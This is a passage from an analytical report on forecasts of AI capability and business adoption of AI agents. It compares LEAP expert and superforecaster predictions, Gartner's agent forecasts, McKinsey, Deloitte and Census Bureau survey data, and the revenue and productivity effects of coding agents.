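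An outdated starting value again explains part of that error. The survey gave a combined run rate of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for December was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still far too low.

Both groups underestimated revenue, but LEAP's panellists overestimated how fast AI would spread through working hours. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew more than fourfold in 2025, while the share of American work hours spent using AI grew by about 40% over roughly the same period. The comparison is crude because the revenue is global and includes private subscriptions, but it suggests that much of the revenue growth came from higher spending per hour of use. Coding agents would have that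 effect, since one programmer can run several at once and each uses far more computing power than a chat. Revenue is therefore a misleading measure of how many people work with AI, though it reflects how intensively they use it better than hours do.

### Questions about agents

None of LEAP's questions about use separates agents from other AI. An hour of work counts as AI-assisted whether a clerk asks a chatbot to draft a letter or reviews payments that an agent prepared.

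In the early surveys, the question closest to delegated autonomy was about self-driving cars. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, but the pooled forecasts varied widely, with a 25th percentile of 7% and a 75th of 46%. In the fourth survey, panellists forecast when three companies with no more than five full-time employees each would first report a valuation of at least $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Companies that small would presumably need agents to do most of their work, although investor enthusiasm could also produce such valuations.

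More recent surveys have covered other subjects. The ninth, in May and June 2026, was about risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes one forecast about release, in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models, but an employer outside the United States who relied on them would still have lost access.

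The tenth survey, in June and July, was about the benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert thought American chatbot users would on average want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if AI progress were rapid. Some panellists expected a minority of heavy users to account for most of that value. The published highlights of these two surveys contain no forecast of how much work organisations will hand to agents.

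### Why careful forecasters ran low

Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends, but progress stayed on the faster one.

LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon suggest that many panellists were still relying on the older trend in spring 2026. An increase from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 or 3.5 hours in December is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. That is the pace METR originally measured for the years since 2019. At the doubling time of 131 days that METR found for the period since 2023, the time horizon would have reached nearly six hours by December. Todd, who had by then corrected his mistake, predicted six hours.

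For later years, the experts expected progress to be slower than even the old trend. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 would mean a doubling time of over three years. The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro follow a similar pattern, with the score roughly doubling in the first year and then taking more than three years to double again. Medians from separate questions don't necessarily describe any one expert's view, but both sets imply a sharp slowdown soon after the survey.

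Expecting a slowdown is often sensible, because fast growth usually ends and a forecaster who assumes it will continue can make much larger errors than one who doesn't. Superforecasters also earned their reputation in geopolitical tournaments, where they may have learned to distrust predictions of dramatic change. Todd finds that they underestimated AI progress the most. But they were more optimistic than the experts about the time horizon, with a median forecast of 2028 for eight-hour tasks.

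Todd's other mistake was to think about test scores in points instead of proportions. Suppose a score rises from 5% to 10% in a year. A forecaster who adds five points a year expects 25% three years later, while one who doubles the score each year expects 80%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but by then the first forecast is far too low. LEAP's experts may have made the same mistake on FrontierMath. Their forecast implied gains of about ten points a year, but models gained about twice that in the second half of 2025 alone.

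These mistakes matter less for a quantity that changes slowly. The share of work hours rose by less than two percentage points in about a year, so a forecaster would have got nearly the same answer by adding points or by multiplying.

The panel has revised its views slightly upward since it began. In the eighth survey, the institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, using a scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

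It is too early to say whether superforecasters' or subject experts' forecasts deserve more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, on AI and other global risks. The two groups were about equally accurate.

### The 23% chance of rapid progress

Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI can outcompete any software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. The blogger titotal showed, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios as the best match for what had happened.

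An adapted version of titotal's example shows the difference. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert thinks 90% of panellists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% will choose it mistakenly if it isn't. The expected share is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

The institute scores such answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer is 36%. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would think rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. The answer equals the expert's own probability if the expert expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

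Probably few panellists did this calculation. One superforecaster said he had misread the question, and the scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages. The 23% average therefore probably mixes panellists' own probabilities with their guesses about the panel, and titotal concludes that nobody can be sure how to interpret it.

The Forecasting Research Institute revised its paper to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario is the closest match, and made the same change to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, said the problem had no large effect on its main findings. Titotal accepts that the rest of the paper stands but would ask experts directly for their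 own probability and use the panel's vote as an additional question that can be scored.

A commenter on titotal's post objected that even the slow scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Metaculus users, whom the commenter considers optimistic about AI, forecast a reliable household robot in mid-2032. Panellists who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes had no way to say so, and the descriptions may have led some to raise their expectations.

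None of this affects the forecasts of test scores, work hours or revenue, which concern quantities that someone can measure.

### Dates for artificial general intelligence

LEAP's eighth survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

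The 2050 forecast is conditional, so it is earlier than the date by which the experts give an even chance overall. If one expert held all the median views, the overall chance would be 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050 and would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

The Metaculus median of about 2033, from early 2026, uses easier criteria, so the gap of 17 years or more doesn't measure how far the two groups disagree. Averaging the two dates would be a mistake.

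Some Metaculus medians have moved later while test scores were rising. This can happen without anyone becoming more pessimistic. Suppose forecasters think there is a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence in each year until it arrives. Their median is then always about six and a half years away, so each year without it moves the date one year later. If the date stays the same for a year, forecasters have become more optimistic. Forecasters may also learn little from rising test scores about the hardest requirement in the criteria.

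LEAP's definition at least requires that companies can buy the system at a tolerable price. Neither date predicts when they will use it.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI agents can now make forecasts themselves. accelxr's *Automated Oracle* reports that GPT-4 did about as well as an untrained crowd in 2023 and argues that agents built for forecasting are approaching the top 2% of human forecasters. They are also fast. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger asked an AI forecaster for the chance that the rate of colds will halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7%, a forecast that can't be judged for a long time.

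The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. In LEAP's fifth survey, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

Several panellists doubted this would mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists their reasons. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems answer different questions. Many of those questions are about weather, sport or financial prices, where access to data helps more than judgement. The institute also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in these doubts, but the doubts come from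 the panel's own written explanations. Good Judgment also reported that superforecasters still led the ranking at the time.

The doubts apply especially to forecasts about agents at work, because there are few measurements of adoption and hardly any of how much organisations let agents do unchecked. Unless it had found better data, an AI forecaster would have started from the same poor 2% figure for work hours in 2025 as LEAP's panellists.

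## Gartner's forecasts and the surveys that test them

Gartner, a technology research and advisory company, forecasts the adoption of agents separately from that of other AI, which LEAP does not. It published several forecasts about agents in the summer of 2025. The earliest deadline is the end of 2026, so none has passed yet. But McKinsey, Deloitte and the US Census Bureau have surveyed companies about AI since the forecasts were published, and their results give an early indication of whether the forecasts are on track.

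### What Gartner predicted

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. ("Agentic AI" is the industry's term for agents and the software built around them.) In the same press release, Gartner predicted that by 2028, 33% of business software applications would include agentic AI, up from less than 1% in 2024, and agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously, up from 0%. In August, Gartner (2025) added that 40% of business applications would include "task-specific" agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%.

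The cancellation forecast concerns adoption, and the forecast about decisions concerns delegated autonomy. The two forecasts about applications concern release, because software vendors decide what goes into an application. An accounting program with a built-in agent could count toward these forecasts even if no customer switched the agent on.

Gartner's two forecasts about applications are hard to reconcile. A logistic curve that rises from 1% at the end of 2024 to 33% at the end of 2028 passes through about 7% at the end of 2026, yet two months after the first forecast Gartner predicted 40% for that date. Perhaps Gartner defines "task-specific agents" more broadly than "agentic AI", but it doesn't say so in either release. The headline of the August release gives 40%, but the body says "up to 40%", which any smaller share would satisfy.

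Gartner doesn't define a decision either. Suppose an agent in a finance department sorts 1,500 e-mails into folders each month without anyone checking, while a clerk still approves every decision to pay or refuse an invoice. If sorting an e-mail counts as a decision, and the department makes 10,000 decisions a month in total, the agent makes 15% of them. If only the invoice decisions count, the agent makes none on its own.

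Gartner discloses little about its method. The only survey data in the two releases come from a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI, and 42% said it had invested conservatively. People who attend Gartner's webinars are probably more interested in new technology than most managers, and a figure for investment can't be converted into a cancellation rate. Both releases refer Gartner's clients to fuller reports, which may give more detail about the method. As published, the forecasts have no resolution criteria and no intervals, and "over 40%" would be correct whether the actual figure was 41% or 95%.

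### Agent washing

Gartner uses the term "agent washing" for rebranding chatbots, AI assistants and fixed automation as agents when they have no substantial ability to act on their own. In June 2025, it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were "real", but it did not name them or explain how it had judged them.

Agent washing makes the 40% forecast for applications difficult to check. Gartner also predicted that most business applications would have a built-in AI assistant by the end of 2025. If vendors then renamed those assistants, 40% of applications could have an "agent" by December 2026 without any change in the software. The forecast would be correct by a count of product labels, but it might be wrong by a wide margin under Gartner's own distinction between assistants and agents.

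In a survey by Gartner (2025), 45% of the marketing technology leaders who were piloting or using agents said that vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. That result fits the forecast of many cancellations, although disappointed customers may also keep a product and wait for the next version.

### How cancellations and growth can both come true

Gartner forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of their AI agent projects. Deloitte, a consulting and accounting firm, has retold this as a prediction that the projects "will fail" because old computer systems can't support them, but Gartner gave different causes. A cancelled project also hasn't necessarily failed. If a company spends $20,000 to learn that an agent can't handle its invoice disputes, and then stops, the project may have been well worth running.

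The number of agent projects can also grow quickly even if companies cancel many of them. Suppose companies had 100 projects under way in mid-2025 and start another 900 by the end of 2027. If they cancel 40% of the total, 600 remain, six times as many as at the start.

The share of companies using agents can also be high. If a company runs three projects, each with an independent 40% chance of cancellation, the chance that it cancels all three is 0.4³, or about 6%. About 94% of such companies would still have at least one agent in use. In practice, a company's projects would share a budget and a finance director, so they would tend to be kept or cancelled together, and the share would be lower than 94%.

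Gartner's release also gives no cancellation rate for ordinary software projects, so readers can't tell from it whether canceling 40% of agent projects would be a bad result or a normal one for new technology.

### McKinsey's large and small companies

The best evidence on whether companies are moving past trials comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online between 4 May and 8 June. They asked how far each respondent's organisation had got with agents, which they defined as systems based on foundation models and "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". That definition excludes a chatbot that only drafts letters.

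Among organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at about 22%.

| Use of agents | Large, 2025 | Large, 2026 | Smaller, 2025 | Smaller, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Experimenting or piloting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
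| None | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

The 13-point increase at large organisations is well outside sampling error, which is about four points either way for the group's 595 respondents in 2026. The share without agents fell by only three points, so most of the increase probably came from organisations that were already trying agents out. If many large companies had abandoned agents, the share without them would probably have risen. But the survey counts organisations, so it can't show how many projects they cancelled.

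Agents also reached few parts of each organisation. No more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling them in any single business function. A company that counts towards the 40% may therefore use agents on its IT help desk but have none in finance, sales or manufacturing.

The survey gives some support to Gartner's view that cost is one reason projects will be cancelled. About one respondent in ten said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of agents, but 60% expected their organisation to spend more on AI in the coming year. Costs seem to be limiting some projects without causing organisations in general to cut back.

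McKinsey counts any organisation with revenue below $1 billion as "smaller", which can include a manufacturer with 2,000 employees. The respondents also chose to answer a survey about AI, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used it. They don't represent all businesses, and the change from one year to the next is more trustworthy than the level in either year.

### Deloitte's 15%

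Deloitte surveyed 501 senior managers and executives in the United States between April and June 2026 for *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026). Only 15% said their organisation had "scaled, orchestrated" use of several agents working across departments. Another 43% said their organisation had deployed agents in more than one function, and 42% said it had tested or deployed them on a smaller scale.

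Deloitte surveyed only organisations that were at least piloting agents, so the three shares add up to 100%, and the share of all companies at its top stage must be lower than 15%. In McKinsey's survey, about 57% of large organisations were piloting or scaling agents. If Deloitte's 15% applied to that 57%, between 8 and 9% of large organisations would have reached the top stage. This is a rough estimate because the two samples differ in country and industry.

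Deloitte's 15% is also compatible with McKinsey's 40%, because Deloitte's top stage requires several agents working together across departments. A bank with one agent that answers thousands of customers a day is scaling agents by McKinsey's measure but hasn't reached that stage.

### One company, several answers

Gartner's surveys differ from each other more than McKinsey's and Deloitte's do. *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that in Gartner's survey of chief information officers and other technology executives, 17% of organisations had deployed agents. In its marketing survey, 81% of respondents were piloting agents or had implemented them. The marketing figure includes pilots, and it comes from people whose job is to buy marketing software.

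Surveys about AI in general find even higher adoption rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

A hypothetical American parts distributor has 300 employees and annual revenue of $90 million. Its clerks use a chatbot to draft letters. Its finance department is piloting one agent that settles invoice disputes, and a clerk approves every payment. Its marketing department has no agents. The table shows how the company would probably answer each survey.

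| Survey | What counts as adoption | Does the distributor count? |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | The firm actively uses AI | Yes |
| Census Bureau, until November 2025 | AI used in producing goods or services | Probably not |
| Census Bureau, since then | AI used in any business function | Yes |
| Gartner, technology executives | The organisation has deployed agents | Probably not |
| Gartner, marketing leaders | Piloting or using agents | No, but yes if the pilot were in marketing |
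| McKinsey | Scaling agents in at least one function | No |
| Deloitte | Scaled use of several agents across functions | No, but the pilot qualifies it to take part |

The distributor can count as an adopter in one survey and a non-adopter in another without changing anything it does. This largely explains how surveys from the same year can report adoption rates of 15% and over 60%.

The choice of respondents affects survey results as much as the wording does. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses, 86% of whom used AI. People who enrol in a business course are probably keener on new tools than the average small-business owner. Only 18% of those AI users used agents, or about 15% of everyone surveyed, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small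 businesses* (2026).

Surveyors can also weight the same answers differently. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. That figure mostly reflects small businesses, because most firms are small. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%, which means that firms using AI employed about 32% of workers. Many workers also use AI on their own initiative. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, estimates that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

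### What American businesses tell the Census Bureau

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the most useful of these sources for measuring change, because it covers a representative sample of businesses and repeats the same question every two weeks. Each round goes to 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in the sample, so each business answers once every 12 weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

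The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. In November 2025, it changed the question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in "any of its business functions". According to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, the measured share nearly doubled to 18%. Combining the old and new figures in one series would therefore show an adoption boom in the winter of 2025 that was mostly due to the change in wording.

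Since then, the share of all businesses using AI has risen gradually, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the results of every survey round.

The bureau has changed the question again. Because of an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" from 19 October 2026, with a note that SI was formerly called AI. It also replaced the examples. The first two rounds with the new wording gave 24.2% and 25.0%. The small initial drop may come from the wording or from noise, and more rounds won't fully separate the two because the bureau no longer asks the old question.

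Larger businesses use AI more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by May 2026. It found no significant increase since December among firms with fewer than 20 employees. This lack of growth among small firms resembled McKinsey's finding about agents, but it didn't last. In the spring, the bureau put AI use among firms with one to four employees below 20%, and Willison's averages of the six survey rounds to early October put it at 23.3%.

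All these figures cover AI of every kind. Until October, the question gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples, so a plumber whose phone system transcribes messages could truthfully answer yes. Companies often call a website chatbot a "virtual agent", so even that example needn't mean an agent in the stricter sense. The share of businesses that use agents must be lower than the headline figure, but the responses don't show how much lower.

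Some respondents don't know whether their business uses AI, and the U.S. Census Bureau lets them answer "do not know." In health care and social assistance, 27.6% of businesses said yes in early October and 63.0% said no. The remaining 9.4% presumably weren't sure. If those businesses use AI as often as the rest, the true share is about three points higher than the published one.

### When half of firms would use AI

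A forecaster can extrapolate the Census figures with the logistic curve, as with AI's share of Google's code. If the share has a ceiling of K, share / (K − share) grows by a constant factor each period.

Take rounded shares of 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, and suppose that every firm will eventually use AI, so K is 100%. The ratio was 18/82, or 0.220, in November and 22/78, or 0.282, eight months later. The monthly growth rate is therefore

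r = ln(0.282 / 0.220) / 8 = 0.031

Half of firms use AI when the ratio reaches 1. Starting from July 2026, that takes ln(1 / 0.282) / 0.031, or about 40 months, which gives a date of November 2029.

If 60% of firms will never use AI, perhaps because they are barbers and builders with little office work, then K is 40% and the ratio rose from 18/22 to 22/18. That gives a higher r, 0.050 per month, but the curve passed its midpoint in March 2026 and is already flattening. Adoption would be 36% in November 2029 and would never reach 50% of firms.

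Both curves pass through the same two points, and later survey rounds have hardly helped to choose between them. When fitted to the unrounded shares for November and July, the curve with a 100% ceiling predicts 23.2% for early October and the one with a 40% ceiling predicts 23.0%. The actual figure was 24.6%, above both. The survey's noise is much larger than the 0.2-point gap between the predictions, since the measured share fell by 1.4 points between two consecutive rounds in early 2026.

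Faster growth is some evidence against a ceiling as low as 40%, because a curve past its midpoint should be slowing down. Firms with at least 250 employees have also passed that level, averaging 40.7% over the six rounds to October. But these firms are a small minority of businesses, and a ceiling for the whole economy depends mostly on smaller firms. The faster growth has also lasted only ten weeks and could be temporary.

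Even with the ceiling fixed at 100%, the predicted date depends heavily on which rounds the forecaster uses:

| Rounds used | Share of firms | Half of firms use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 and early February 2026 | 17.3% to 17.5% | 2051 |
| Mid-November 2025 and late July 2026 | 17.3% to 21.8% | August 2029 |
| Mid-November 2025 and early October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | December 2028 |
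| Late July and early October 2026 | 21.8% to 24.6% | February 2028 |

Small errors in the measured share also change the forecast a lot. In the rounded example, a July share of 21% instead of 22% would have lengthened the wait from 40 months to 55, and a share of 23% would have shortened it to 31. Forecasters can reduce this problem by fitting the curve to all the rounds or by averaging over 12 weeks, as Kent Applied does.

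Commentators have misread short stretches of this survey before. Willison recalls a chart that Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published in September 2025. It seemed to show AI use by the largest firms falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. On the broader question, AI use by the same group rose from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October. A forecaster who took the dip as a sign that adoption had peaked would have been badly wrong within a year.

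### Companies' plans as forecasts

Businesses' plans, as reported in the Census survey, have also been accurate predictors of AI use. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that around 9% of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that the actual share at the end of June was in line with this. The following winter's answers implied a share of 22% within six months. Between mid-May and late July 2026, the measured share ranged from 20.6% to 21.8%. A forecast based on those answers would have been within about a point and a half, whereas a forecast of no change from 18% would have been roughly three or four points too low.

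Plans for larger changes have been less reliable. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the next year. In the 2026 survey, only 14% reported that it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys. The share expecting a reduction in the coming year has nevertheless risen to 39%.

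Plans to deploy agents resemble the predictions about staff more than those about AI use in the next six months. In Gartner's survey of technology executives, 17% of organisations had already deployed agents, and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Among large organisations surveyed by McKinsey, the odds of adoption grew 1.8-fold in a year. At that rate, 17% would become about 40% in two years. To pass 60%, the odds would have to grow about 2.7-fold each year.

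Deloitte's respondents looked further ahead, and 61% expected most of the agents in use within four years to be generally autonomous, with people overseeing them. Only 21% considered their business processes prepared for agents. A company can buy a subscription within six months of deciding to, but this forecast depends on executives coming to trust agents they haven't yet used and redesigning the processes in which those agents will work.

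## Coding agents: where use followed capability quickly

Most companies have to redesign work around autonomous agents before they can rely on them. Programmers had less to redesign because their work was already text on a computer, and they had long used automatic tests to catch one another's mistakes and version histories to undo them. As models improved in 2025 and 2026, programmers adopted agents within months. Much of what sped up adoption in programming is missing from other office work, so programming may be a poor guide to how quickly agents will spread there.

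### Why programming came first

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a company's accounting software accept invoices in Swiss francs. The agent edits the code, but the compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects one line. The agent corrects the line and runs 400 existing tests. Two fail because of a rounding rule, so it fixes the rule and reruns the tests. If a mistake still gets through, the programmer can restore yesterday's version in a minute.

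Tests do much of the checking, so even an unreliable coding agent can be worth using. If a programmer still has to spend five minutes reviewing each attempt, an agent that succeeds only one time in five saves an average of seven minutes on a task that would otherwise take an hour.

Programmers can also build the tools an agent lacks. If an agent can't reach the order database, a programmer can write a connector that afternoon, while a clerk has to ask the IT department. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 tools made for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads.

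*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about how they use AI in software development. Seven companies used only assistants that write or explain code on request. Four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code or analysing logs, and one ran several agents together. Nobody reported an agent completing a whole stage of development by itself.

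Most of these uses were close to the code, where compilers, tests and logs catch some of the errors. Deciding what the software should do, or how its parts should fit together, depends on knowledge scattered across the company, and no program can check the answer. One company in a safety-regulated industry had agents that could assess the risk of a malfunction, but it kept them out of regular use because it couldn't document the limits of their behaviour. The interviewees were recruited through professional networks and knew AI well, so the interviews are better evidence of why companies hold back than of how many do.

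### How fast use grew

Claude Code's revenue run rate passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, a year after its release, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts it above $6 billion at the end of March, $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion in June. If those figures are right, spending on Claude Code grew more than fivefold in about four months.

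Growth then slowed. Huxiu cites the data firm TickerTrends, which estimated that Claude Code grew 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August while OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, grew 20.8%. At those rates, Claude Code would double in about a year and Codex in about 15 weeks.

OpenAI's experience suggests that use can track capability closely. In Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman says that Codex existed in the first half of 2026 but "no one was talking about it". Sales took off in the third quarter, after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, and businesses overtook consumers as the company's largest source of revenue. But OpenAI also cut prices and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for general office tasks, so the better model can't account for all of the growth.

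OpenAI announced 6 million weekly users that July and 20 million in August. The July figure combined Codex with ChatGPT Work, and the August figure may do the same, so both counts may include people who never write code.

Surveys and public code give lower estimates of adoption than the growth in sales might suggest. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, about 20% of organisations, and 31% of the larger ones, were scaling coding agents. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 128,018 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that estimated 22% to 29% used coding agents. In another study they cite, project owners accepted 84% of the changes people had made with Claude Code. The agent's own success rate may be lower, because programmers can discard failed attempts before anyone else sees them.

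### Revenue without the multiplication

According to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of pay-per-use sales by 13 and adding 12 times a month of subscriptions. If customers run a burst of large jobs in those four weeks, the formula counts the burst 13 times.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, published in October 2026, replaced these estimates with revenue the company had booked. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports annual revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. American rules require auditors to check the annual figures in a prospectus but not the quarterly ones.

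Anthropic's quarterly figures below come from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI publishes no accounts. Its second-quarter figure comes from Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Its third-quarter figure was given by the company's finance chief and reported in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The 2025 figure is an estimate from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which reports that revenue nearly tripled in a year.

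| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.5 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |

Four times Anthropic's booked revenue of $17 billion is $68 billion, which broadly confirms the $65 billion run rate that sources had given for the end of July.

OpenAI's run rate was less dependable. The company indicated to investors that its September figure was nearly $70 billion, and later told them it was almost $50 billion. According to a Reuters report in Business Standard, the gap came mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting, which includes sales through cloud companies. A forecast that OpenAI would reach $60 billion would have been right or wrong depending on which figure the resolution criterion named. Anthropic's total depends less on the accounting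 method. It pays cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and they brought in half of its revenue last year, so subtracting those payments would lower the total by roughly 8%.

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. It was doubling about every 2.3 months in the second quarter and every 5.4 months in the third. At the third quarter's pace, revenue would still grow 4.6-fold in a year, but forecasts that extrapolated tenfold growth from the spring would have been too high within months.

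Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Nolan reports that they cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters, and adding that back raises third-quarter growth only from 47% to 52%. OpenAI probably took some customers, but the two companies' combined revenue growth also slowed considerably, to 48% in the third quarter, unless OpenAI's revenue had fallen sharply in the second. Still, one slower quarter after an exceptional one is weak evidence of saturation, and a market that grew 48% in three months doesn't look saturated.

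These totals also include uses other than coding. At $14 billion in June, Claude Code would have been roughly 30% of Anthropic's run rate. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) credits the company's early focus on coding with attracting business customers, and most revenue comes from businesses that pay by use. Some of the revenue isn't ordinary deployment. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who violated its terms, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* suggests that these probably include rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers.

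### More code and slightly more software

Rising sales suggest that programmers find agents worth paying for, but they don't measure how much more software programmers produce. Programmers' own impressions are unreliable. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers working on projects they knew well took 19% longer when they used AI, yet they believed it had made them faster. Canale and Soulis contrast this trial with an earlier experiment in which AI sped up programmers by 56% on a single well-defined task. A programmer who has maintained a project for years already knows where everything is, so has less to gain from AI.

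The 2025 result is now out of date. METR's later experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low. Even the top of that range is small compared with the growth in the amount of code.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with data on their use of AI tools, and compared developers who took up a tool with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with agents that a programmer steers interactively and 180% with agents that work autonomously. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

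Their explanation is that human steps hold back the rest of the chain. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and persuade people to use it. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, and Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that each is a poor replacement for the other. A simple production formula with that elasticity is

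releases = (w × C^(-3) + (1 − w) × H^(-3))^(-1/3)

C is the amount of coding and H the amount of human work around it, both set to 1 before the agents arrive, and w is the weight on coding. With C at 2.8 (180% more coding) and H unchanged, a weight of 0.57 reproduces the 30% rise in releases. The formula then gives a striking ceiling:

| Coding (C) | Human work around it (H) | Rise in releases |
|---|---|---|
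| 2.8 times as much | unchanged | 30% |
| unlimited | unchanged | 32% |
| 2.8 times as much | 1.5 times as much | 87% |

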